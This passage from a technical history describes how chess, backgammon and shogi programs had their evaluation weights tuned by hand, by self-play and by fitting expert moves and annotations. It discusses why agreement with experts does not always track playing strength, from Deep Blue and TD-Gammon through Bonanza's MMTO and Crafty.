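Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu, another member of the Deep Thought team, moved to IBM, where they and Joseph Hoane built Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Despite their experience with Deep Thought, the developers still set most of Deep Blue's weights by hand. They relied less on automatic methods, which included some work by Gerald Tesauro, whose backgammon program had learned from self-play.

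The team worked by hand partly because the most serious gaps were often missing features, which adjusting the existing weights cannot supply. The hardware of an intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, could not detect when each side had a single bishop and the two stood on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team added a software patch, which slowed the machine and caused anomalies in its search. Campbell and colleagues write that the missing features were important enough to justify the patch.

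The first version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team judged its search good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. The number of features grew from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Several of the new ones addressed problems seen in the games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin had earlier beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0, which helped persuade the team to take him on as a consultant. Games against strong humans could expose weaknesses that two versions of the same program might share.

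The larger evaluation function was also harder to tune. Campbell and colleagues call its 8,000 features an "embarrassment of riches" and say their relative values were difficult to set. The team wrote software to help with tuning and to display the evaluations. The weights were programmable, but the features were built into the chip, so if the team later needed another feature, it had to do without or put together a substitute from existing ones.

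Hand tuning remained common well after Deep Blue. In 2004, Gomboc and colleagues wrote that chess programmers repeatedly adjusted weights by hand over many years, because the main way to tell whether a change had helped was to play many games against other programs.

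## Backgammon: expert preferences and self-play, 1987–2001

Gerald Tesauro, who contributed to Deep Blue's tuning, had earlier trained some backgammon programs on an expert's scores for moves, others on an expert's choices between moves, and others on games they played against themselves. Backgammon also involves deciding whether to raise the stakes, which requires a program to estimate how good its position is, not just which move is best.

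In backgammon, two players move their pieces in opposite directions around a track of 24 spaces, according to the roll of two dice, and the first to take all their pieces off the far end wins. Landing on a lone enemy piece, called hitting it, sends it back to the start. Two or more pieces on a space block the opponent from landing there. With 21 distinct rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, every ply multiplies the number of positions by roughly 400. This makes deep search impractical, so programs depend heavily on the evaluation function.

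### Scores from an expert

Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski began with a neural network that scored a move from the positions before and after it. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989), they explain that they scored moves because people find it very hard to put an absolute number on a position. Tesauro, a strong player, acted as the expert. The training set had 3,202 positions, each with scores from −100 to +100 for the few moves that seemed worth a comment. The training program usually skipped the other moves, but sometimes showed them to the network with a random score between −65 and +35, since a move without a comment was probably bad.

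The two researchers measured agreement with the expert on 1,000 test positions and also played the networks against Gammontool, a commercial program of intermediate strength:

| Network | Move agreement | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 54.0% | 59% |
| Gammontool's features as inputs | 49.3% | 54% |
| No hidden units (a weighted sum) | 48.5% | 50% |
| No noise in training | 49.9% | 45% |
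| No hand-designed features | 48.8% | 41% |

The four weaker networks differ in agreement on the test positions by at most 1.4 percentage points, less than the sampling error for 1,000 positions, but they won between 41 and 54 per cent of their games. Leaving out the moves with random scores lowered a network's win rate against Gammontool by 10 to 15 percentage points but its agreement by only about 5, perhaps because the network then saw too few bad moves. Tesauro and Sejnowski warned that agreement on test positions was not necessarily related to playing strength.

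The researchers also added about 150 hand-made positions to correct particular faults. In one textbook position, White was far behind late in the game and had to hit a lone black piece to have a real chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored the hit 0.95 but scored a move that blocked another space near home 0.98. In most positions of this type, no hit is available and the blocking move is correct, so the training data had taught the network to score it highly. The network did not learn the exception from this one position, even with a large negative score for the blocking move, and needed about 20 designed examples of the same choice. A larger random sample of ordinary positions would hardly have helped, because the choice almost never comes up.

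The network also tended to pile pieces onto a space it already held, which wastes them. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski traced this fault to an input unit that switched on both when a move captured a valuable space and when it merely changed the number of pieces there. Because the network had learned to favor the first kind of move, it favored the second as well. Giving each its own input fixed the fault without any change to the training positions.

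The network beat Tesauro 11–9 in a 20-game match, but it still made at least one potentially fatal mistake in nine of the games and won five of those by luck. The researchers estimated that it would win only 35 to 40 per cent of games against an expert in the long run.

### Choices between two positions

*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1988) proposed training a network on pairs of positions that the player could move to, with a target output of 1 if the expert preferred the first and 0 if the expert preferred the second. The expert only has to play and does not have to score every alternative by hand, which would take far too long.

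A network that only compares positions might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, or change its preference when the same two positions swap places. Tesauro ruled out both problems by building the network from two identical halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number, s. The two numbers enter the final unit with opposite signs, so its output depends on s(a) − s(b). Swapping the positions turns an output of 0.7 into 0.3, and the preferences can't form a cycle because they follow the order of the s values. With a logistic output unit, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section. After training, one half can serve as an evaluation function on its own.

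The data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. Separate networks handled five types of position. Agreement rose from 58 to 65 per cent in the largest and hardest category and by six points in two of the specialised categories, but hardly changed or fell slightly in the other two. Each test set had only 200 positions, so some of these differences may be chance. The new networks were much smaller, with about 300 weights each instead of 8,000. Adding hidden units didn't help, so the networks had none, and each half was a weighted sum.

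With comparison training, the share of games won against Gammontool rose from 59 to 64 per cent, and against Tesauro from about 35 to 42 per cent. The gain against Tesauro is less certain because the old networks had played only 100 games against him. The clearest change was in the worst moves. The old system made an atrocious blunder about every other game, often for no apparent reason, while the new one made fewer and milder mistakes that Tesauro could understand. Comparison training also removed the random scores given to moves without comments, which Tesauro thought might explain part of the improvement.

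Tesauro expected the new design to help with decisions about doubling the stakes, because each half-network evaluates a position by itself, while the old network could only score a move. But training only compared positions that a player could reach on the same turn, so these evaluations could still contain errors that those positions shared.

### Learning from self-play

Neurogammon, a program Tesauro trained on recorded expert games, won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that estimates the chances of four outcomes: an ordinary win or a gammon for either side. A gammon is a win before the opponent has taken any pieces off the board, and it counts double.

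The network picked the moves for both sides by choosing the position with the best expected result. After each move, the training program compared the new estimate, Y(t+1), with the previous one, Y(t), and changed the weights by

α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × sum over k from 1 to t of λ^(t−k) × gradient of Y(k).

Here α is a small step size, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate Y(k). The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. Suppose White's estimated winning chance drops from 0.60 to 0.52 and λ is 0.5. The formula lowers the estimate for the earlier position in proportion to the drop of 0.08, weights the correction half as much for the position before that, and so on back through the game. At the end, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Because this ties the predictions to real outcomes, giving every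 position the same score would not satisfy the training rule, although it could have in Samuel's example of counting the squares on the board.

Training started from random weights, and early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent and protect its own pieces. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, the new program greatly surpassed Neurogammon. Self-play also supplied far more games than any expert could record, so this result doesn't show that game results are a better target than expert moves when the amount of data is equal.

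TD-Gammon's results against some of the world's best players improved with each version:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | 13 |
| 2.0 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | 7 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | 1 |

Luck with the dice can strongly affect results over so few games, but expert analysis supported these results. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, analysed dozens of the program's games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own. Version 2.0 also had more training and a two-ply search, so not all of the improvement came from the evaluation function.

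TD-Gammon also showed that experts had been wrong about some common opening moves. For 30 years, almost all of them had slotted on certain opening rolls, which means leaving a lone piece on a valuable space in the hope of covering it next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated the two pieces furthest from home. This move produced better results in rollouts, in which TD-Gammon played each resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice. Tournament players tried it with success, and slotting on those rolls virtually disappeared. In 1989, Tesauro and Sejnowski had listed slotting among the advanced tactics that their expert-trained network had learned. Higher agreement with the experts of that time would have made a network more likely to repeat their mistake.

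### Errors that siblings share

TD-Gammon played at master level even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, where a point is the stake for an ordinary win. Master play often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro's explanation was that the possible moves lead to very similar positions, so the network's errors in evaluating them are also similar and largely cancel out when the moves are compared.

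For example, suppose three moves are really worth 0.20, 0.17 and 0.05 points, and the network estimates 0.32, 0.28 and 0.17. It overestimates them by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.12. The best two moves differ by only 0.03, but the network still ranks all three correctly.

This is the shared offset from the first section, in a program that played at master level, but it arose differently. TD-Gammon's training tended to reduce such offsets, because it corrected each estimate towards later estimates and finally towards the game's result. The offset was an error that remained after this training.

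The errors no longer cancel when a player has to decide about the stakes. Either player can offer to double them. The opponent must then give up the game at the current stake or play on for twice as much, with the sole right to make the next double. Ignoring gammons and later doubles, giving up a game with a stake of 1 costs exactly 1 point. Playing on with a winning chance of p has an expected result of

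2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

Accepting a double is better than giving up and losing 1 point if the chance of winning is above 0.25. Suppose the true chance is 0.23 and the network estimates 0.28. The program accepts the double and loses an average of 1.08 points instead of 1. At the original stake, an error of 0.05 in the winning chance changes the expected score by a tenth of a point, the size of error that Tesauro calls common. The error affects only one side of the comparison, because the loss from giving up is fixed and the network doesn't estimate it.

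Tesauro left doubling out of TD-Gammon's training. A separate program handled it by feeding the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s. The few real problems Robertie found in TD-Gammon's play included minor doubling errors. Experts had noticed a similar pattern with weaker programs, whose rollouts were usually reliable for choosing moves but less so for doubling. Mistakes in playing out a position affect similar moves in similar ways, so the comparison between moves can be right even when the estimated value of the position is wrong.

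### Combining values and choices

Temporal-difference learning compares a position with the positions that follow it, while learning from expert choices compares siblings, the positions that alternative moves would produce. Utgoff and Clouse drew this distinction in 1991 and combined both methods in one procedure, as Gomboc, Buro and Marsland note in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*. Both methods can adjust the same weights, since a function that gives every position its true value also ranks siblings correctly.

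Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With five discs, the program that learned only values still had to examine 56 positions to find a solution. The program that learned only from choices needed 32, the minimum, after asking the expert for 31 choices. The combined program, which asked the expert only when its last prediction had been badly wrong, also reached the minimum, with 24 requests, but it took 409 weight adjustments instead of 11.

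Utgoff and Clouse suggested that a program could learn quickly from an expert and then use values to correct any mistakes it had learned. Their experiment didn't test this, because the "expert" was an exhaustive search that always found the best move.

### Temporal differences and comparison training in chess

Chess programs search much deeper than backgammon programs, so they have to evaluate positions unlike those that occur in their games. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, therefore trained their program KnightCap on the positions at the end of each search's principal variation. KnightCap started with standard piece values and all its other weights at zero. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games over three days against people and programs on an internet server. When the researchers trained it instead on positions from the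 games themselves, it gained only about 200 points in 300 games. The positions used in training also mattered when Gomboc and colleagues tuned Crafty, as their attempts using only static or quiescence scores failed.

Baxter and colleagues also faced the problem of opponents' blunders that Samuel had met in checkers. They ignored increases in the score unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move, so that the program wouldn't learn to rely on mistakes.

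Self-play worked much less well for the chess program KnightCap than it had in backgammon. A version that trained for 600 games against itself scored only 11 per cent in 100 games against the version trained online. Dice give backgammon games variety, but a deterministic chess program tends to repeat similar games. Online, human and computer opponents led KnightCap into positions that it misjudged and that strong players could force. Good starting weights also mattered. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games.

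Tesauro also applied comparison training to chess, in work published in 2001. According to Gomboc and colleagues, Tesauro used a database of expert positions to show that Deep Blue's 1996 evaluation function gave too little weight to king safety. The Deep Blue team raised those weights for the 1997 rematch with Kasparov, and later analysis showed the change was important. Expert choices could reveal the error because many moves, though not all, affect the king's safety. The match result can't show how much the change helped, because the team had also redesigned the rest of the evaluation function.

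## Shogi: forty million weights fitted to professional moves, 2006–2014

Learning from expert moves greatly improved shogi programs, although chess programmers had mostly failed to get large gains this way. Shogi resembles chess, but players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Games last longer than in chess, and players have more moves to choose from. In the largest training set, each expert move had about 82 alternatives, compared with about 29 in a typical chess position. Being ahead in pieces matters less than in chess, especially late in the game, so a program depends more on judging where the pieces are relative to each other and to the kings.

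According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), shogi programs played at amateur level at best until Kunihito Hoki, a chemist at the University of Toronto, wrote Bonanza in his spare time. Hoki recounts in his slides *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* (Optimal Control of Game-Tree Search) that he came across the computer chess literature in the summer of 2004. He decided to write a shogi program that considered every legal move, as chess programs did, and used ideas from his work on controlling chemical reactions to teach it to evaluate positions. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2006.

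Hoki described the training method later that year in *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006). He had fitted more than 10,000 weights to about 60,000 games, and he believed his method was the first automatic one of practical use in chess or its relatives. Kaneko and Yamaguchi, who adapted it for their program GPS Shogi, reported in *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi* that Hoki's training took about three months. Shogi programmers call it the Bonanza method. Hoki and Tomoyuki Kaneko developed it into Minimax Tree Optimization (MMTO) and published a full account in 2014.

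### One round of training

A round begins with a search of every legal move in every training position. The search looks one ply ahead and then plays out captures, and the program stores the position in which each line ends. It then takes the score after the expert's move, subtracts the score after an alternative, and puts the difference x into

T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.0273x)).

The loss sums these values over all alternatives in all positions. A pawn is worth roughly 120 points on this scale. If the expert's move scores 100 points higher than an alternative, that comparison adds 0.06 to the loss. A tie adds 0.50, and a deficit of 100 points adds 0.94.

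Beyond that the curve is almost flat. Cutting a deficit from 500 points to 400 lowers the loss by only about 0.00002, while turning a tie into a lead of 100 lowers it by 0.44. With the same steepness, the Bradley–Terry loss falls four times as much when the deficit is cut from 500 to 400 as when the tie becomes a lead. Kaneko and Yamaguchi (2010), in a longer paper with the same English title as their first, explain why Hoki preferred the flat curve. Game records contain blunders as well as brilliant moves whose merit a shallow search can't detect. Both produce large deficits, and neither should have much influence on the weights. For a similar reason, some of the Deep Thought team had favoured a weaker force for larger errors.

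Next, the program works out whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the loss. It then moves the weight by exactly one unit in the direction that reduces the loss, however steep the slope. Most methods make larger changes where the slope is steeper, but in shogi the slopes for common and rare features differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing the value of a pawn by 500 points altered the average loss by 0.04, while the same change to a promoted lance, a much rarer piece, altered it by 0.0004. A step size that suited the pawn would have barely changed the weights of rare features.

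Small steps also keep the stored search results usable for longer. New weights can change which line a search selects, making the stored end positions out of date. Steps of one unit rarely do this, so the program makes 32 updates before it searches all the positions again.

### The constraint and the penalty

The full objective that Hoki and Kaneko minimise has two more terms:

J(w) = sum of T(s(d) − s(m)) + λ × (sum of piece values − 6,500) + 0.00625 × (sum of the absolute values of all other weights).

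Here d is the expert's move, m is an alternative and s is the score the search returns. The second term keeps the total of the 13 piece values at 6,500, an average of 500 each. The program sets λ to cancel the median of the 13 slopes, so each update raises six piece values by one, lowers six by one and leaves one unchanged.

Without this constraint, the program could usually lower the loss by scaling up all the weights, because most comparisons in the data are already right and scaling widens the chosen move's lead. Hoki and Kaneko saw this when they fitted piece values to 1,000 games with Tesauro's comparison training, which has no such constraint. The function ranked 94 per cent of the pairs correctly, and after about 100 rounds all the piece values kept rising in fixed proportion, even though the proportions could still be improved. In MMTO, the value of a pawn also kept rising when the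 researchers switched the constraint off, but it settled within 100 rounds when the constraint was on.

The third term keeps weights small when little evidence supports them. A weight of 160 adds 160 × 0.00625 = 1 to the loss, which is the most that one comparison can add. A feature that helps with only one comparison therefore can't justify a weight above 160, and the weight of a feature that helps in some positions and hurts in as many others tends to return to zero. Without this term, the fixed steps would let the weight of a feature seen twice grow as fast as the weight of one seen in every game.

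Hoki and Kaneko tested the penalty on their largest evaluation function. Without it, agreement on the training games kept rising, but agreement on games kept out of training fell after about 50 rounds. After 200 rounds, 0.2 per cent of the weights were zero. With the penalty, 96.3 per cent were zero, leaving about 1.7 million of nearly 47 million in use. Deep Thought's team had relied on stopping training early instead of using a penalty.

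### Agreement and strength for each set of features

The researchers collected 48,566 games from well-known tournaments. Professionals played more than 30,000 of these games with one to ten hours a side. All but 1,000 games went into the main training set, which supplied about 4.5 million expert moves and 368 million comparisons. The program used each pair of position and move only once, because standard openings recur in many games. When two players chose different moves in the same position, the comparisons between those two moves cancelled out.

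The researchers built the evaluation function in four stages, and it was a weighted sum at every stage. The features added after the piece values are combinations of pieces on particular squares. One applies when a player's king and two gold generals, which are often used as defenders, stand on three given squares.

| Features added | Weights added |
|---|---|
| Piece values | 13 |
| One king and one other piece | 60,876 |
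| Both kings and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| One king and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

At most about 2,800 of these features are present in any one position, so the program can evaluate positions quickly despite the size of the tables.

To measure strength, Hoki and Kaneko ran 52,000 games against a 2008 version of GPS Shogi, whose weights were mostly hand-tuned. When both programs examined the same number of positions per move, MMTO training with the first two groups of features raised Bonanza's score from 11.2 per cent after the first round to 59.4 per cent, and its Elo rating from 1800 to 2210. Comparison training with the same features and starting weights reached at most 19.5 per cent, an Elo rating of 1910. Hoki and Kaneko attribute most of MMTO's advantage in matching professional moves to the constraint and the fixed steps.

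Adding the features with both kings slightly improved agreement and rating. The last group improved them more, raising agreement on the held-out games to 37 per cent, the highest of any version. At equal search depth, the full function won about 80 per cent of games against the version without the last group. By the Elo formula, this is a lead of about 240 points, although a match between two versions of one program may exaggerate the difference.

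The full function kept its advantage in deeper searches, winning 77 per cent of games when both versions searched two plies and 84 per cent when both searched eight. The searches used in training had gone only one ply deep before playing out captures. Nowatzyk had suspected that shallow tuning searches were holding Deep Thought back. In shogi, such searches were at least enough to produce weights that worked well in deeper ones.

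The rate of agreement with expert moves is useful for comparing versions of a program on the same positions, but it means little by itself. One of the best shogi programs in the world reached 37 per cent. Samuel's signature tables ranked the master's move above all others 38 per cent of the time, yet the checkers program that used them never came close to the best players. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a checkers player has far fewer legal moves to choose from.

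Hoki and Kaneko also tried the method in chess. They added 39,312 weights for the king and one other piece to Crafty, which already had a carefully tuned evaluation function, and fitted them to 13,440 games between strong players on an internet server. This moderately increased both Crafty's agreement with strong players' moves and the number of chess problems it solved. They reported no matches, so the experiment doesn't show whether Crafty played better.

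### Does a lower loss mean stronger play?

Hoki and Kaneko used the 13 piece values to test whether sets of values with lower losses also played better. They drew 444 random sets of starting values, scaled each to the required total and trained it for 100 rounds on 1,000 games. The runs ended at many different local minima, some much better than others, which made the comparison possible. They repeated the experiment with 78 random starts and training searches of two plies, and the resulting programs played nearly 900,000 games against each other.

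The correlation between the loss and the Elo rating was −0.60 when training used one-ply searches and −0.86 when it used two-ply searches. The correlations are negative because a lower loss means closer agreement with the professionals' moves. Squaring them shows that about 36 per cent of the variation in ratings was associated with the loss for one ply, and about 74 per cent for two. Two-ply training also produced stronger programs, with an average rating of 41 against −17 for one-ply training. In a match between the best set of weights from each group, the one-ply set won 43.6 per cent of the games.

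Deeper search probably helps because it removes some tactical noise. When a one-ply search ranks another move above the professional's, the weights may be wrong, or the search may be too shallow to reach the reply that justifies the professional's move. A second ply resolves some of these cases, so the remaining disagreements are better evidence about the weights.

This is strong evidence that fitting expert moves can measure something useful, but the conditions were favourable. Thirteen weights are too few to fit the quirks of nearly 100,000 expert moves, and every program had the same features and search. The experiment also compared finished runs that had started from different values, so it doesn't show whether strength keeps rising with agreement towards the end of a single run, which is where Deep Thought had problems.

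### Games by weaker players

If a program learns by matching human moves, the humans' strength should matter. Hoki and Kaneko trained the full function on games from an internet shogi site, using 47,566 games from each of five rating bands. Each resulting program then played 1,000 games against the one trained on the tournament records:

| Players' ratings | Games won |
|---|---|
| 1010–1279 | 33% |
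| 1280–1489 | 35% |
| 1490–1769 | 39% |
| 1770–2049 | 43% |
| 2050 and above | 42% |

Programs trained on stronger players' games played better, up to a point, but the differences were surprisingly small. Players in the top band were rated at least 770 points above those in the bottom band, but the programs trained on the two groups' games were only about 70 points apart by the Elo formula. Weak players make many different mistakes, and fitting millions of moves together may average out much of the error.

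The design also helped the programs trained on amateur games, however. For all but the last group of features, training started from weights that Hoki and Kaneko had already fitted to the tournament games. Those weights reflected some of the professionals' knowledge, so the test probably understates how much weaker examples hurt a program. The amateur games were also much faster, at 30 seconds a move, so the gap between the top amateur band and the professionals may partly reflect the difference in thinking time.

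In a small experiment, Kaneko and Yamaguchi found that about 200 professional games and about 200 amateur games gave similar piece values. The loss function and the range of scores over which the search was exact could change these values more. With a pawn fixed at 128, the professional games gave the rook, one of the strongest pieces, a value anywhere from 446 to 1,030, depending on those two choices.

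### The championships, 2006–2013

Hoki released Bonanza's program files in 2005 and its source code in 2009, and other developers took up the method. Hoki and Kaneko list the top five programs in each World Computer Shogi Championship and mark those that used MMTO, an earlier version, a variant or a learning method it had influenced:

| Year | Champion | Marked programs in the top five |
|---|---|---|
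| 2006 | Bonanza | 1 |
| 2007 | YSS | 2 |
| 2008 | Gekisashi | 2 |
| 2009 | GPS Shogi | 5 |
| 2010 | Gekisashi | 5 |
| 2011 | Bonkras | 5 |
| 2012 | GPS Shogi | 5 |
| 2013 | Bonanza | 5 |

Bonanza itself also finished third in 2008 and second in 2011. Kaneko and Yamaguchi also report that learning programs took the first eight places in the 2010 championship.

Tournament results alone can't separate the effect of a better evaluation function from a team's other improvements that year. Bonanza's search was also unusual for a shogi program in 2006, and rivals could take more from its published code than the training method. GPS Shogi used a hand-made evaluation function from 2003 to 2008, switched to a variant of Hoki's method in 2009 and won that year's championship. Kaneko and Yamaguchi had already played the two kinds of function against each other in the same program, and a version with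 about 22,000 learned weights beat the hand-tuned one by 76 games to 32.

### Where more agreement stopped helping

The same experiments also showed signs that matching professional moves more closely eventually stops improving play. Kaneko and Yamaguchi retrained the 22,000-weight function with a cap on the total size of the weights, expecting this to cure overfitting. On 200 held-out games, they tracked disagreement, a smoothed count of the alternatives that scored above the professional's move in each position. It fell from 4.08 to 3.95 over the later rounds of training. Five versions from these rounds each played 40 games against the version without the cap. The earliest won 23–17 and the last drew 20–20, and none had a statistically significant lead. Scores on two sets of shogi problems showed no trend either.

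Forty games are too few to detect a small improvement, since chance alone often shifts the result by three games or more. The results are compatible with a slight gain or a slight loss in strength. They show that lower disagreement on unseen games did not, by itself, prove that the program was better.

The 2010 experiment was larger. Kaneko and Yamaguchi took the evaluation function of GPS Shogi, with about 4.7 million weights, and set everything except the piece values to zero. They then trained it for six rounds on professional games. After each round it played 40 games against the old hand-tuned program and 40 against the version that had won the 2009 championship:

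| Round | Move agreement | Against hand-tuned | Against 2009 champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 16–24 | 4–36 |
| 2 | 40.4% | 26–14 | 4–36 |
| 3 | 41.9% | 31–9 | 7–33 |
| 4 | 42.6% | 32–8 | 11–29 |
| 5 | 43.0% | 29–11 | 18–22 |
| 6 | 43.5% | 35–5 | 13–27 |

Agreement and strength both rose overall, but not in proportion. Between the first and second rounds, agreement rose by nearly four percentage points, but the result against the champion didn't change. Over the next three rounds, agreement rose by less than three points, while wins rose from four to 18. In the last round, agreement improved again, but the program did better against one opponent and worse against the champion. Kaneko and Yamaguchi note that this drop may be chance, but also see it as a hint of how hard it is to improve against several opponents at once.

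The agreement figures depend on details unrelated to playing strength. Before training, when the function contained only piece values, the professional's move had the top score in 68.1 per cent of positions if ties counted, but in only 15.3 per cent if they didn't. Most quiet moves don't change the material, so they tied. The test games also differed from round to round, because agreement varied so much between collections that the researchers could not settle on a standard set. GPS Shogi's 43.5 per cent therefore does not mean that it evaluated positions better than Bonanza, which scored 37 per cent.

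### Training on what wins games

*Optimizing Objective Function Parameters for Strength in Computer Game-Playing* (2013), by Yoshikuni Sato and three colleagues, argues that closer agreement with expert moves does not always make a program stronger and that no one had established how the two are related. The researchers still trained on expert games but used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the parameters of the objective function. The algorithm scored each candidate objective by the Elo rating of the program it produced, and the resulting programs beat those trained with conventional objectives.

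In *Learning Weights of Training Data by Game Results*, Sato and Takahashi (2014) applied the same idea to the training examples. They objected that measuring agreement with expert moves gives a position where only one move avoids immediate defeat no more weight than a position with several good moves. They also expected human mistakes to matter more as programs approached the level of top professionals.

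Their method assigns an importance to each part of the training data. They began with 50 random sets of importances, trained an evaluation function on 10,000 games with each set, and had the resulting programs play each other. The algorithm then drew new sets near those of the two strongest programs and away from that of the weakest. Each new program replaced the lowest-rated one. They repeated this for 400 steps, which took about 12 days on 33 computers, and then tested the best program in 2,000 games against one trained with equal importances.

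The new program won 56.1 per cent of its games when the importance depended on the stage of the game, and 58.1 per cent, a lead of about 57 rating points, when each game had its own importance. Much of this gain came from selection alone, as the best of the 50 random sets had already won 52.3 and 55.2 per cent in the two versions. The gains are modest beside those that Hoki's method brought to shogi, but they came from changing only the importance, with the same features and games.

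The learned importances were highest late in the game, where small differences in piece positions often decide the result, but fell over roughly the last five to ten moves. By then one side is usually clearly winning, and the training search is too short to find the forced checkmates that explain the moves. Games from amateur and women's tournaments tended to receive lower importances, while the professional tournaments hardly differed from one another. This fits Hoki and Kaneko's finding that the players' level mattered less once it was high enough.

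The algorithm also favoured games with strong defensive formations around the king, which programs were known to handle well. In the test games, the new program built one of these, the silver crown, 175 times, compared with 61 for the old program. The new program stayed in the simpler Mino castle 77 times, down from 131. A style of play that suits a professional may not suit a program, and move agreement doesn't measure whether it does.

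### Positions that professionals avoid

Changing the importance of recorded games can't supply positions that are missing from them. A program's search constantly reaches positions that no professional would allow. Samuel had the same problem with the empty entries in his tables. The penalty in MMTO keeps the weights for such positions at zero unless the training searches reach them. This prevents wild evaluations of the positions those searches miss, but the program learns nothing about them.

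Programs can generate some of the missing examples from self-play, random moves or the ends of their own searches. *自己対戦棋譜を利用した半教師あり学習による将棋の評価関数の学習*, a study of learning from self-play records, added positions from a program's games against itself to the expert data, labelling each with the move the program chose. The researchers selected positions by the gap between the scores of the best and second-best moves, to keep only those where the choice seemed reliable. The best version won 56.8 per cent of its games against a program trained on expert games alone.

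This gain is about as large as the one Sato and Takahashi got by changing the emphasis, though the programs and opponents were different. The program chose the added moves itself, so they did not come from a stronger player. The gain therefore suggests that expert games left gaps that even imperfect labels could partly fill. It was the best of several results, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

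Agreement with professional moves was a good guide to strength in shogi while programs still had large errors to correct, as long as researchers compared versions of the same program on games kept out of training. It became less reliable once the remaining differences were small, because it gave no extra weight to the moves that decide games. It also did not measure whether a score matched the chance of winning, which researchers can check by plotting scores against game results.

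## Preferences from annotated chess games, 2003–2015

Strong players often annotate important chess games afterward, marking positions and moves with standard symbols such as "!" for a good move and "??" for a very poor one. These annotations are the closest precedent in games for the data used to train reward models, because the annotators judge options instead of playing them.

### Ranking positions as annotators did

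In 2003 Gomboc and colleagues presented a way to tune an evaluation function so that it ranked positions in the same order as annotators did. They used 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a series of books covering important games. Annotators had marked each position with one of seven symbols, ranging from a decisive advantage for Black through equality to a decisive advantage for White.

The symbols give an order but no distances, so the researchers measured agreement by counting pairs. They used a standard statistic, Kendall's tau:

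tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose an annotator marks one position as winning for White, one as slightly better for White and two as equal, and the program scores them 2.0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The program ranks four of the six pairs in the same order as the annotator and one in the opposite order. The pair of equal positions counts as neither, so tau is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

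Samuel's coefficient C is similar in form to tau, but Samuel compared only siblings, which are positions reached by different moves from the same position. Gomboc and colleagues compared every position with every other, which made 211 billion pairs. Offsets that siblings share do not cancel when positions with different parents are compared, so they tend to lower tau.

Tau rose steadily as the chess program Crafty searched deeper, from 0.21 at one ply to 0.64 at ten. Programs play better when they search deeper, so this suggested that tau was related to playing strength. The researchers then set 11 of Crafty's weights to 50, on a scale where a pawn is worth 100, and adjusted them to raise tau on a random sample of 32,768 positions. At intervals they played the tuned version against the original, from two sets of starting positions:

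| Tuning rounds | Score in 60 games | Score in 400 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 51.0% |
| 400 | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.2% | 49.5% |

The values of the bishop and knight rose to about 285, close to Crafty's hand-set 300, and the program regained its original strength. After round 300, tau kept rising but the scores fell slightly. The researchers wondered whether they were seeing what the Deep Thought team had seen, although the decline is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

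A second run, which started from Crafty's own weights, went wrong more clearly. Tau rose from 0.42 to 0.51, while the tuned program's score against the original fell from about 51 per cent to between 34 and 43 per cent in the last two matches. The weight for king safety had grown from 100 to 362, and a related weight had changed so that the evaluation depended heavily on the safety of the program's own king and not at all on that of the opponent's.

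In 2003 the researchers did not know why, but in a later paper Gomboc and colleagues blamed the sample. More than half of the annotated positions favoured White and only about a quarter favoured Black, so the tuning made the function less accurate in the rarer categories and more accurate in the common ones. The annotators' habits may also have mattered, because about 99 per cent of the positions they marked as decisive favoured the player who had just moved. A function could therefore raise tau by scoring positions lower for the player about to move, and a heavy penalty for weaknesses around that player's king might have had this effect.

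The researchers repeated the run on a sample with equal numbers of positions for each symbol and each side to move. The two king-safety weights no longer grew uncontrollably, and the program mostly scored close to 50 per cent. However, the new run also used much shorter searches, so it doesn't prove that the original sample alone caused the earlier problems.

In this run the penalty for blocked pawns began to fall. Crafty's author had set it high because the program played blocked positions badly against humans. The annotators had no reason to mark such positions down, since they are fine for a player who understands them. Tuning a program to match correct judgements of positions can therefore remove a weight that steered it away from positions it plays badly.

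### Fitting the moves of weaker players

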